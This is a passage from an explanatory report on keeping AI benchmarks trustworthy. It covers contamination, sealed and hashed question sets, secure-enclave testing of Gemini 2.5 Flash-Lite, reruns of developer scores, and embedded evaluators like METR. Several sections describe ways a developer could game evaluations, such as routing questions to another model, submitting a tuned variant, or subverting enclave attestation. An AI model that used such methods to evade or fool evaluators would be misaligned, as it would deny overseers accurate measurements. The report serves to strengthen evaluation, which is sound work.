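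Al-Lawati and colleagues object that refreshed tests take a lot of work and make progress hard to track. Suppose one model scores 70% on the March questions and a newer one scores 74% on the June questions. The newer model may be better, or the June questions may be easier. Testing the newer model on the March questions does not settle this, because it may have trained on them. The evaluator has to run the older model on the June questions, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

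### Why a recent date is not enough

Tan and colleagues caution that recently published test questions can still be contaminated. A question that appeared yesterday may be a reworded textbook exercise, and a new article may repeat paragraphs from an old one. A model may also have trained on material published after its announced cut-off, particularly if the company kept adjusting it after the main training run. An agent with web access could look up the answer.

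Test makers therefore have to check for similarity as well as dates. *Continual-ARC* tested each proposed new rule by writing a program to solve it and running that program on all 1,920 public tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Six rules were discarded because their programs also solved between one and three public tasks. This check is more thorough than a search for matching text, but it works only when a short program can express the whole question.

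CASP's assessors have long separated proteins that resemble known structures from those that do not. A team can predict a protein's unmeasured shape by adapting the known shape of a close relative. The question is new, but it tests a different ability from predicting a shape without a similar known structure to work from.

### A sealed examination for language models

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an event that combines secret questions with a fixed deadline for the models. They model it on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants know the rules but not the problems. It would work as follows:

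1. The organisers publish the rules, including the answer format, the time limits and which tools are allowed. They invite outsiders to propose problems and bar those people from entering models.
2. A small committee chooses the problems, checks them for overlap with existing material and seals them. The types of task stay secret too.
3. Teams freeze their entries. A team can submit a complete model for the organisers to run, or promise not to change a model that runs on its own servers.
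4. The organisers run every entry with the same harness and report the scores for each task.
5. They publish the problems, the scoring code and the harness so that others can check the results.

This would prevent a team from tuning its model to the questions, choosing the harness that gives it the highest score, or testing 27 variants on the sealed problems and publishing the best. Outsiders could look for errors in the answer key afterwards, which they cannot do with a permanently secret test. If they found a bug in the scoring code, the organisers would have to rerun every entry.

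The company behind a closed model would still receive the questions on its servers, but this matters less than for ARC-AGI's semi-private set because the organisers intend to publish the questions anyway. The company could also secretly change the model during the event or route hard questions to a different one, and Cruz and Aji admit that a promise cannot rule this out. They suggest sending some questions twice to detect inconsistent behaviour, and reporting results for closed models separately from results for models the organisers ran themselves.

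The results would also depend on which few tasks the committee chose. A model that is strong at most things could do badly if three of ten tasks involved its one weakness. Every event would also need a new set of good problems from people willing to keep them secret. The proposal has not been tried yet.

### A design with 1,000 questions

A smaller organisation could combine several of these methods. It might write 1,000 mathematics questions to the same instructions and assign them at random to three parts, so that any differences in difficulty between the parts are due to chance.

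| Part | Questions | Who receives them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 200 | Everyone | Practice and checks of the answer key |
| Semi-private | 300 | Companies whose closed models take the test | Up to four scores a year for each developer |
| Sealed | 500 | Nobody outside the organisation | One score for each finished system that a developer hands over |

A developer that receives four scores a year can still choose to publish only the highest. Near 50% accuracy, a score on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points. If a developer tests four equally good versions whose errors are independent, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. The score on the sealed part is fairer because the developer has to choose a version before receiving any score on that part.

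On the first day, the organisation publishes a cryptographic hash of each secret question. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. Before hashing, the organisation adds a different random code to each question. Otherwise, someone who guessed a question's exact wording could confirm it by computing the hash.

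The organisation retires the semi-private questions after a year, or sooner if one turns up online, and publishes them with their answers and random codes. Anyone can then recompute the hashes to check that the questions have not changed since the first day. If the hashed text includes the answer, this also shows that nobody changed the answers to favour a model. But the hashes don't prove that the questions stayed secret or that the organisation calculated the scores honestly. Cruz and Aji would publish a single hash of the whole encrypted test, which is simpler, but nobody could check it until the organisers released everything.

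To replace the retired questions, the organisation can move 300 questions at random from the sealed part, which keeps the expected difficulty the same but leaves only 200 sealed questions. If it writes 300 new ones instead, it should test older models on the old and new sets to check whether the difficulty has changed. It should retire the whole benchmark once the best systems score so high that most of their remaining errors come from mistakes in the answer key.

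### How large a gap can this design detect?

If a model has trained on the public questions, it should score higher on them than on the sealed ones. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/200 + 0.25/500) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

The gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, to be statistically significant at the 95% level. If the true inflation is 5 points, the comparison will detect it only about 22% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the organisation would need nearly 1,600 questions in each part.

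Adding sealed questions alone would not help much. The 200 public questions give an imprecise score, so the gap would have to exceed 7 points even with unlimited sealed questions. If a closed model cannot take the sealed part, the organisation has to compare its scores on the public questions and the 300 semi-private ones, which raises the threshold to about 9 points.

ARC-AGI-2's sets are even smaller, with 120 tasks each, so the threshold near 50% accuracy is almost 13 points. But ARC Prize accepts a submitted system's new score only if its public and semi-private scores are within 3 points of each other. If the tasks were random draws, an honest system at 50% would pass this check only about 36% of the time. Matching the difficulty of the two sets improves those odds, but many honest systems could still fail by chance.

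The organisation can make the comparison more sensitive by also testing models that finished training before anyone wrote the questions, like the older ones in the TruthfulQA study. If many such models score 3 points higher on the public part, the organisation can subtract 3 points from every other model's gap. If the models' question-by-question results have a correlation of 0.5, this lowers the threshold for the 200 public and 500 sealed questions from about 8 points to 6.

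None of these comparisons can detect a leak that affects both parts equally. ARC Prize watches for a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores, because this can mean the semi-private tasks have leaked too. In the 1,000-question design, the organisation could also compare the semi-private part with the sealed part, but at accuracies near 50%, the gap would have to exceed about 7 points to indicate a leak.

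## Can a closed model be tested without showing its developer the questions?

An evaluator with 500 sealed mathematics questions can test an open-weight model by downloading it and running it offline. A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there in readable form. Otherwise, the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Weights are very expensive to produce, and anyone with a copy could run the model without paying or remove its safeguards.

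Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given an outsider readable weights of a leading model just to keep a benchmark secret. They also note that some outside evaluators do receive weights, usually because those evaluators have close ties to the developer and need to look inside the model.

### Promises not to keep the questions

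Evaluators usually send the developer their questions and rely on a contract. The developer agrees not to train on the questions, and sometimes also to store nothing once the model has answered, a policy known as zero data retention. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work for Google DeepMind, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such agreements have long kept outside test prompts confidential. An evaluator can hardly check this claim, because a copy in a company's log file doesn't affect the model's answers.

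The security company Dragos found a way to check part of it. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and login keys, some of them for empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone opened a link or used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. It found attackers stealing prompts from three companies that host AI models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October.

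In the other two breaches, the attackers took some requests marked for zero data retention, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). An attacker inside a host's systems can copy a prompt while the model is still processing it, before the host would delete it. Prompts can also leak without a break-in. The Chinese AI company MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted web links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, stored the links in logs and opened some of them.

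OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many hosts, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a host's entry points for particular models), some only as a precaution. Earlier that month, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a breach at another host.

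Dragos tested ordinary commercial services, not the contracts between evaluators and leading developers. Its traps could reveal that someone had used the contents of a prompt, but not whether anyone had trained a model on it. The breaches matter for sealed tests because they show that a host can sincerely promise to keep nothing and still leak the prompts. An evaluator could plant similar traps among its test questions, but they would not detect a thief who only copied the questions.

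Evaluators who type questions into a consumer chatbot have even less protection. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models.

### How a secure enclave works

Encryption normally protects data only while it is in storage or travelling over a network. A computer has to decrypt a question to answer it, and its operator can then read the question. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected environment whose contents the operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain how it works, starting with the chip.

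A manufacturer such as Intel or AMD burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, the rest of the scheme fails.

**Encrypted memory.** Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An engineer at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

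**Attestation.** The evaluator also needs to know which program will receive the questions. As the software loads, from the firmware up to the application, each layer computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next one before starting it. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation. It includes a random number chosen by the evaluator, so nobody can present an old attestation as new. It also includes a public key created inside the enclave, which lets the evaluator set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

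**Reproducible builds.** A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. The software's makers therefore publish the source code and set up the build so that everyone who compiles it gets an identical file. The evaluator can then compile the code, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so the evaluator has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

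Even if the evaluator has correctly identified the program, the program might upload the questions to the developer. An administrator with remote access might also change the software after the chip has signed the attestation. Both parties therefore need to know every way data can leave the enclave.

In the simplest case, the parties can read all the code. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs only who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the attestation before entering a balance.

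Testing a model is harder because the code itself may contain secrets. The developer doesn't want to reveal how it runs the model, and the evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each party hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network. A program checks the hidden parts against the list before the run, so the evaluator can approve code without reading all of it.

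The result can still reveal something about the test. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it gives the developer at most about 9 bits of information. The model's full answers would reveal far more, because they often restate the questions. The parties therefore have to agree before the run on who receives the output.

### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, five organisations announced that they had used this method on a closed model. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it on prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. The procedure has seven steps:

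1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any grading code.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test to work with.
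5. Each party uploads its real files and code, with any secret parts of the code hidden.
6. Each party reviews the other's visible code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved operations.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they chose in advance.

Because every run needs both approvals, the evaluator can also limit how many scores a developer gets, which helps against adaptive overfitting.

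AVERI's test ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The prompts came from the reserved part of the AILuminate safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses, and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

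AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The partners published no safety score, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about Gemini. They wrote the technical account themselves, and half of its 30 authors are affiliated with Google.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 tests of the H100, not from the pilot. They found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

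Larger models will need more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 H100s, and the connections between them would have to be encrypted too. For tests of AI agents, a sealed enclave would also have to block web searches or supply a copy of the web pages.

Google also risked relatively little in this pilot. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the model to more than a year before the announcement, and Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that the company was testing Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by March 2026. A developer might be less willing to upload its newest and most valuable model.

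### Could Google still have read the prompts?

An enclave is meant to stay private unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude. That is a reasonable assumption when the cloud operator has no interest in the test. In this pilot, however, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and Trask and colleagues disclose three further weaknesses:

- Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore relied on Google to confirm what software Google's machine was running.
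- Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not reproduce the exact build, because Google's build process uses private signing keys.
- Some of the code that ran Gemini remained proprietary, and AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor confine it to approved operations. Google would have had to rewrite too much of it for a pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

Google might therefore have been able to read the prompts without Intel's help. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong. To see them, Google would probably have had to deliberately subvert its own cloud security product, and it had little reason to do that for a small test of an old, cheap model. The enclave also protects better than a contract does against accidents, such as someone later adding an ordinary server log to a training set. But a developer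 would have a stronger motive to cheat if the score decided whether it could release a model.

Using a cloud company with no stake in the result would remove much of this weakness, especially if the evaluator checked the chip makers' signatures directly. In an earlier trial, in 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried a similar method on Microsoft's cloud, so the operator was neither the model's owner nor the evaluator. The secure computation took just over a minute. But the trial involved no secrets, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset.

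A neutral cloud company would still have physical possession of the machine. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from Intel's enclave system. An operator who did this could forge attestations without the chip maker's cooperation.

Outsiders can also get in through faulty software. NEAR AI, which runs models in enclaves for paying customers, disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had exploited a flaw in the program that serves its models. The intruder could have observed users' requests on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. Attestation does not prevent this, because a correctly identified program can still have a flaw.

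In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Andrew Miller (2026) describes another enclave host whose breached server was running in a mode that bypassed the protection. He knows of only one professional audit of the software these hosts use, and volunteer reviewers have repeatedly missed serious flaws. A temporary enclave for a single test gives an intruder less time than a public service does, but someone still has to find the flaws before the questions go in.

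### Is the tested model the one that people use?

AVERI could not see the weights, and could not have identified the model from them anyway. The seven-step procedure does not compare the uploaded model with the one behind Google's public service. A developer could upload a more cautious version, or privately test 27 variants and submit the best one. Even if the weights are identical, the public service may add hidden instructions or filters that change how the model responds to harmful requests.

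An evaluator can check for large differences by sending some public prompts to both versions. Suppose each version responds harmfully to about 10% of 300 public prompts. If the two sets of responses are independent, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. A gap of more than about 5 points would then suggest that the versions differ. A smaller gap would not show that they are the same. A developer could also route familiar public prompts to a different model.

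In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) also run the benchmark in an enclave, but they propose letting users later verify that the model they are talking to is the one that passed the audit. This requires the company to serve users from an enclave as well, with an attestation that includes a hash of the weights. Their prototype used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, so it did not have to protect a valuable secret as the Gemini pilot did. The proposal may become more practical if companies move their public services into enclaves. Andrew Miller notes that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service.

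### What the evaluator can and cannot check

In Trask and colleagues' general design, the evaluator receives only aggregate results. This protects the developer more, because the evaluator cannot use thousands of detailed answers to train a rival model. But the evaluator also cannot look for faults in the test harness, clusters of related failures or signs of memorisation. Code inside the enclave could check for these problems, but only if the evaluator had thought of them before the run. AVERI avoided this difficulty by decrypting and grading the responses itself.

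In the Gemini pilot, "double-blind" means that Google could not see the prompts and AVERI could not see the weights. The term is a fair description of that secrecy, but it could mislead readers about the grading. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the drug, whereas AVERI's graders knew whose model they were judging. This knowledge could affect the grades, since people can disagree about whether a response is harmful. To make the grading blind in the medical sense, AVERI could mix in responses from other models and remove the names.

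An enclave also cannot show that a model never trained on the questions before the test. AVERI depended on MLCommons and its suppliers for that assurance. The suppliers wrote the prompts under nondisclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within its own working groups. The attestation would have looked the same even if a supplier had reused a prompt from an earlier project. Google could also have trained on AILuminate's practice prompts, which resemble the reserved ones.

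To rule out earlier exposure to the exact questions, the developer could publish a hash of the finished weights before the evaluator has new questions written. The enclave would then confirm, before the test, that the uploaded weights matched the hash.

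## What does testing by an outside party add?

Even when a test stays sealed, readers have to trust whoever ran and scored it. An outside party can check the result in four ways, which need different kinds of access and can reveal different errors.

| Check | What the outsider needs | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the score | The model's saved answers and the answer key | Arithmetic mistakes, dropped questions, faulty scoring |
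| Rerunning the test | The model, the questions and the harness | Altered or hand-picked results, undisclosed settings |
| Repeating it with new questions | The model, the harness and new questions of the same kind | Contamination, adaptive overfitting |
| Auditing the questions and harness | The questions, answer key, code and records of how the makers built the test | Wrong answers, leaks in the harness, a biased choice of questions |

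Suppose a developer announces a score of 79.2% on the 500-question mathematics test. An outsider with the saved answers counts 380 right, which is 76%. The developer had left out 20 questions on which the model ran out of time and divided by 480. The outsider can discover this without running the model, but can't tell from the saved answers whether the developer ran the test ten times and saved only the best run. Rerunning the test can reveal that, because a lucky result is unlikely to repeat.

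Rerunning a test doesn't reveal whether a model was trained on its questions, so detecting this contamination requires new questions. New questions may not expose a faulty answer key, though, because if the same people write them, the new key may contain about as many mistakes. An auditor has to solve the questions to find those mistakes.

Such work can find many errors, even in a test written by experts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

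An auditor can also examine how the makers chose their questions. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that each solve half of all tasks of a certain kind. If a test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second zero. They say Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, has a milder form of this bias because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. The test therefore puts those five models at a disadvantage against any new one.

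### Leakage in scientific research

Researchers in many sciences now use machine learning to make predictions, and they make similar mistakes with test data. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered earlier reviews that had found leakage, meaning flaws that let information about the test answers reach a model. The reviews identified 294 affected papers in 17 fields. These are only the known cases, so we can't infer from them what share of all papers has the problem.

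Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old. All the papers contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

One cause was how researchers had filled gaps in their data. Suppose a country's income figure for 1990 is missing, and a program estimates it from the rest of the record, including whether a war broke out that year. The estimate then contains a hint of the answer, and if the record is in the test set, a flexible model can use that hint to "predict" the war.

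Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the original scores, and Kapoor and Narayanan found that none of the errors were visible in the text of the papers. They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", a form justifying the separation between their training and test data. They believe the sheet would have made the leakage detectable in each of these cases. This depends on researchers answering accurately, so an outsider would still need the data and code to check their answers.

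### Do developers report their scores honestly?

Epoch AI compared the reported GPQA Diamond scores of eight models with scores from its own runs. The models were released between 2023 and 2025, each by a different developer. Seven of the reported scores came from the developers. The eighth, for Mistral Large, came from a third party that Mistral endorsed.

The reported scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The 2.8-point difference was for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta reported at 69.8% and Epoch measured at 67%. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

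This is good evidence against large false claims, but the comparison could easily have missed small ones. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Most of that margin comes from luck in which questions GPQA Diamond contains. Both parties used the same questions, so that luck affects both scores equally, and a comparison that removed it could detect smaller differences.

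Six of the seven scores from developers were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. If developers' scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 1 time in 16. This weakly suggests a slight upward bias, which could come from choosing favourable settings.

The comparison cannot show whether a model is contaminated, because GPQA's questions are public and a model trained on them, as Soofi S was, would score too high in both runs. A rerun of the published model also cannot show how many unpublished variants the developer tried, and trying many was the complaint against companies on Chatbot Arena.

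### Why honest reruns disagree

Two parties can get different scores from the same model without either making a mistake, because most models answer partly at random. Suppose a model always gets 330 of the 500 mathematics questions right, always gets 70 wrong and has an even chance on the other 100. Its average score is 76%, but scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so two runs will often differ by a point or two.

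The number of attempts can matter much more. If the developer counts a question as solved when any of four attempts is right, the same model solves about 94 of the 100 uncertain questions, and its score rises to about 85%. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who compares one company's 85% with another's 76% will draw the wrong conclusion.

Limits on time, tools and length also affect the score. In the FrontierMath harness that Epoch AI describes, a model can run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. It can use 1,000,000 tokens (fragments of words), including both what it reads and what it writes. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. A tester who allowed only 100,000 tokens would mark many problems wrong because the model had not finished working on them.

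In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch tested the public release in April 2025 and got about 10%. The public release was not the same model that OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The difference in scores did not show that either party had reported a false result.

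These differences are greater for AI agents, which combine a model with other software, called a harness. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has warned that a better harness could let a weaker model beat a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Many benchmarks also have their own scoring rules and scripts, which Wohnig and colleagues say make results hard to reproduce or compare.

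An outside tester can check a developer's claim by running the test with the developer's exact settings, and can compare models fairly by running it again with the same settings for every model. A tester who does only the second run can't tell whether the developer exaggerated its score or used an unusual harness.

### Tracing leaks in a leaderboard for agents

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on programming, web browsing, science and customer service. They examined nine configurations, each a benchmark paired with particular agent software, and looked for three ways in which answers could reach an agent:

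- **Training exposure.** The answers were public early enough to enter the model's training data.
- **Retrieval.** The agent can find the answers while it is taking the test, for example on the web.
- **Harness leaks.** The software running the test gives the agent something it should not see, such as a worked example that includes a test answer.

The auditors rated each route in every configuration as open, partly open, closed or unknown. They rated a route closed only if they had complete evidence that it was, so missing records never counted in a benchmark's favour. None of the 27 ratings was "closed".

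An open route shows only that a leak was possible. Retrieval was open in seven configurations and partly open in two, but the auditors could not confirm that any agent in them had retrieved an answer. They confirmed harness leaks in four configurations, three in the current software and one in an older version. A rerun with the same software would have repeated those leaks.

The audit also depended on judgement. Two of the researchers rated the evidence separately and agreed on 90 of 117 detailed points. Their initial ratings of whether a leak had occurred matched for only four of the nine configurations. They settled the differences by going back to the evidence, but another team might have settled some of them differently.

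Yang and colleagues then tested a claim that models have memorized SWE-bench Verified. Liang and colleagues had found that models could often use a bug report alone to identify the files that a programmer changed to fix the bug. The models did this much better on SWE-bench tasks than on tasks from other projects, which suggested memorization, but the other projects might have been harder.

To control for that, Yang and colleagues paired 199 SWE-bench tasks with similar bug fixes from the same projects. They found that 63 of the SWE-bench reports and 57 of the comparison reports named a changed file, so a model needed no memory to answer. They removed every pair with such a report, and one pair in which both tasks concerned the same bug, which left 100 pairs.

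GPT-4.1 named a correct file in 71% of the SWE-bench tasks and 61% of the comparison tasks. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 23 points, so the result is compatible with no effect of memory or a large one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points and a similarly wide interval. The researchers would have needed about 350 pairs to detect a true gap of 10 points 80% of the time. Even a clear gap would not have proved contamination, because the people who selected SWE-bench Verified kept tasks with well-written descriptions.

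The researchers also tried to measure whether models could reproduce the actual fixes, using a program that looked for matching lines of code. Two of them then checked a sample of the answers by hand. The program had found only one of the five answers that both judged to be genuine reproductions, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its results. Without this check, an auditor might have reported that the models hardly ever reproduced a fix, when the program was missing most of the cases.

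### FrontierMath and its funder

An outside tester may have reasons to favour the developer, or may not be free to publish. Both concerns came up in January 2025, when the extent of OpenAI's control over FrontierMath became public. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI also had the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout.

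The agreement had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI as its funder without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3 the following month. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most had believed only Epoch would use their work.

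Epoch conceded that it should have insisted on being open with its contributors. It also defended the benchmark in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, where it disclosed that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. It added that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests.

That last point is true of a company's private measurements, since a developer that fools itself will make worse decisions, but it is less true of the scores a company announces. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI broke the promise or tuned its models to the scores, but outsiders had no way to check.

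Epoch's remedy was a holdout of 50 problems, which it was still finishing when it published its reply. OpenAI would receive the statements of these problems but not the solutions. Epoch could then compare a model's score on the holdout with its score on the other 250. If the model solves about a quarter of the problems, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.1875/250 + 0.1875/50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

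where 0.1875 is 0.25 × 0.75. The gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be significant. A holdout of this size could expose massive memorisation, but would probably miss an inflation of 5 points. OpenAI could also have paid experts to solve the 50 problems, although this would be slow, as typical FrontierMath problems take a specialist several hours.

The agreement left Epoch AI free to test any model and publish the results, an important protection. But Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with anyone else, so a second organisation could not audit them on its own initiative. Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

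### Evaluators inside the company

Running a benchmark on a model can't answer every question, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has begun to work inside the companies that build them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR sent the companies drafts for information, not for approval. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had influenced the process.

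In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company equipment and much the same access as its own risk staff. According to EconoTimes, METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning. This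 matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published part still contains more than a company's headline figure would. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

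An outside reviewer with access to a company's private documents can also find differences between them and its public statements, which rerunning a benchmark would not reveal. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR saw a central estimate just below 2 in the private version, where Anthropic also thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

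Outside reviewers can strengthen a company's case as well as weaken it. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence persuaded it that the conclusion was right.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave METR a similar reason for the November redactions, which were meant to remove information that could speed up competitors. This reason is plausible for evidence about how a company does research so fast. But the same rule could also hide evidence that is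 merely embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which kind was removed when the company decides what counts as sensitive.

### Who is independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

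METR's criticism of the August report suggests that these ties have not stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings. They could still affect which questions it asks or how firmly it words its conclusions, and readers would not see that. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can report a problem but cannot make Anthropic fix it or guarantee its own continued access.

Outside evaluators differ in their financial ties to Anthropic. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluators from the consulting company Accenture, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's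 programming tool, Claude Code.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it has an interest in keeping Anthropic as a client. Anthropic said that evaluators should be paid from a common fund or by governments, and that it was paying Accenture directly because neither option existed yet.

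OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the findings come out after OpenAI has released the model.

### The case for proctored community tests

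Wohnig and colleagues want to take testing out of the hands of any single company or test maker. They object that the owner of a private benchmark controls who may take it, which questions it contains and how to score them. Their proposed platform, PeerBench, would work more like a supervised examination:

1. A network of volunteers and organisations, called validators, writes secret questions and reviews one another's work.
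2. The validators publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance, so nobody can change them unnoticed.
3. Every model takes the test in the same sealed computing environment, which keeps a signed record of its answers.
4. The validators later reveal a random selection of the questions, so that others can look for errors and earlier leaks.
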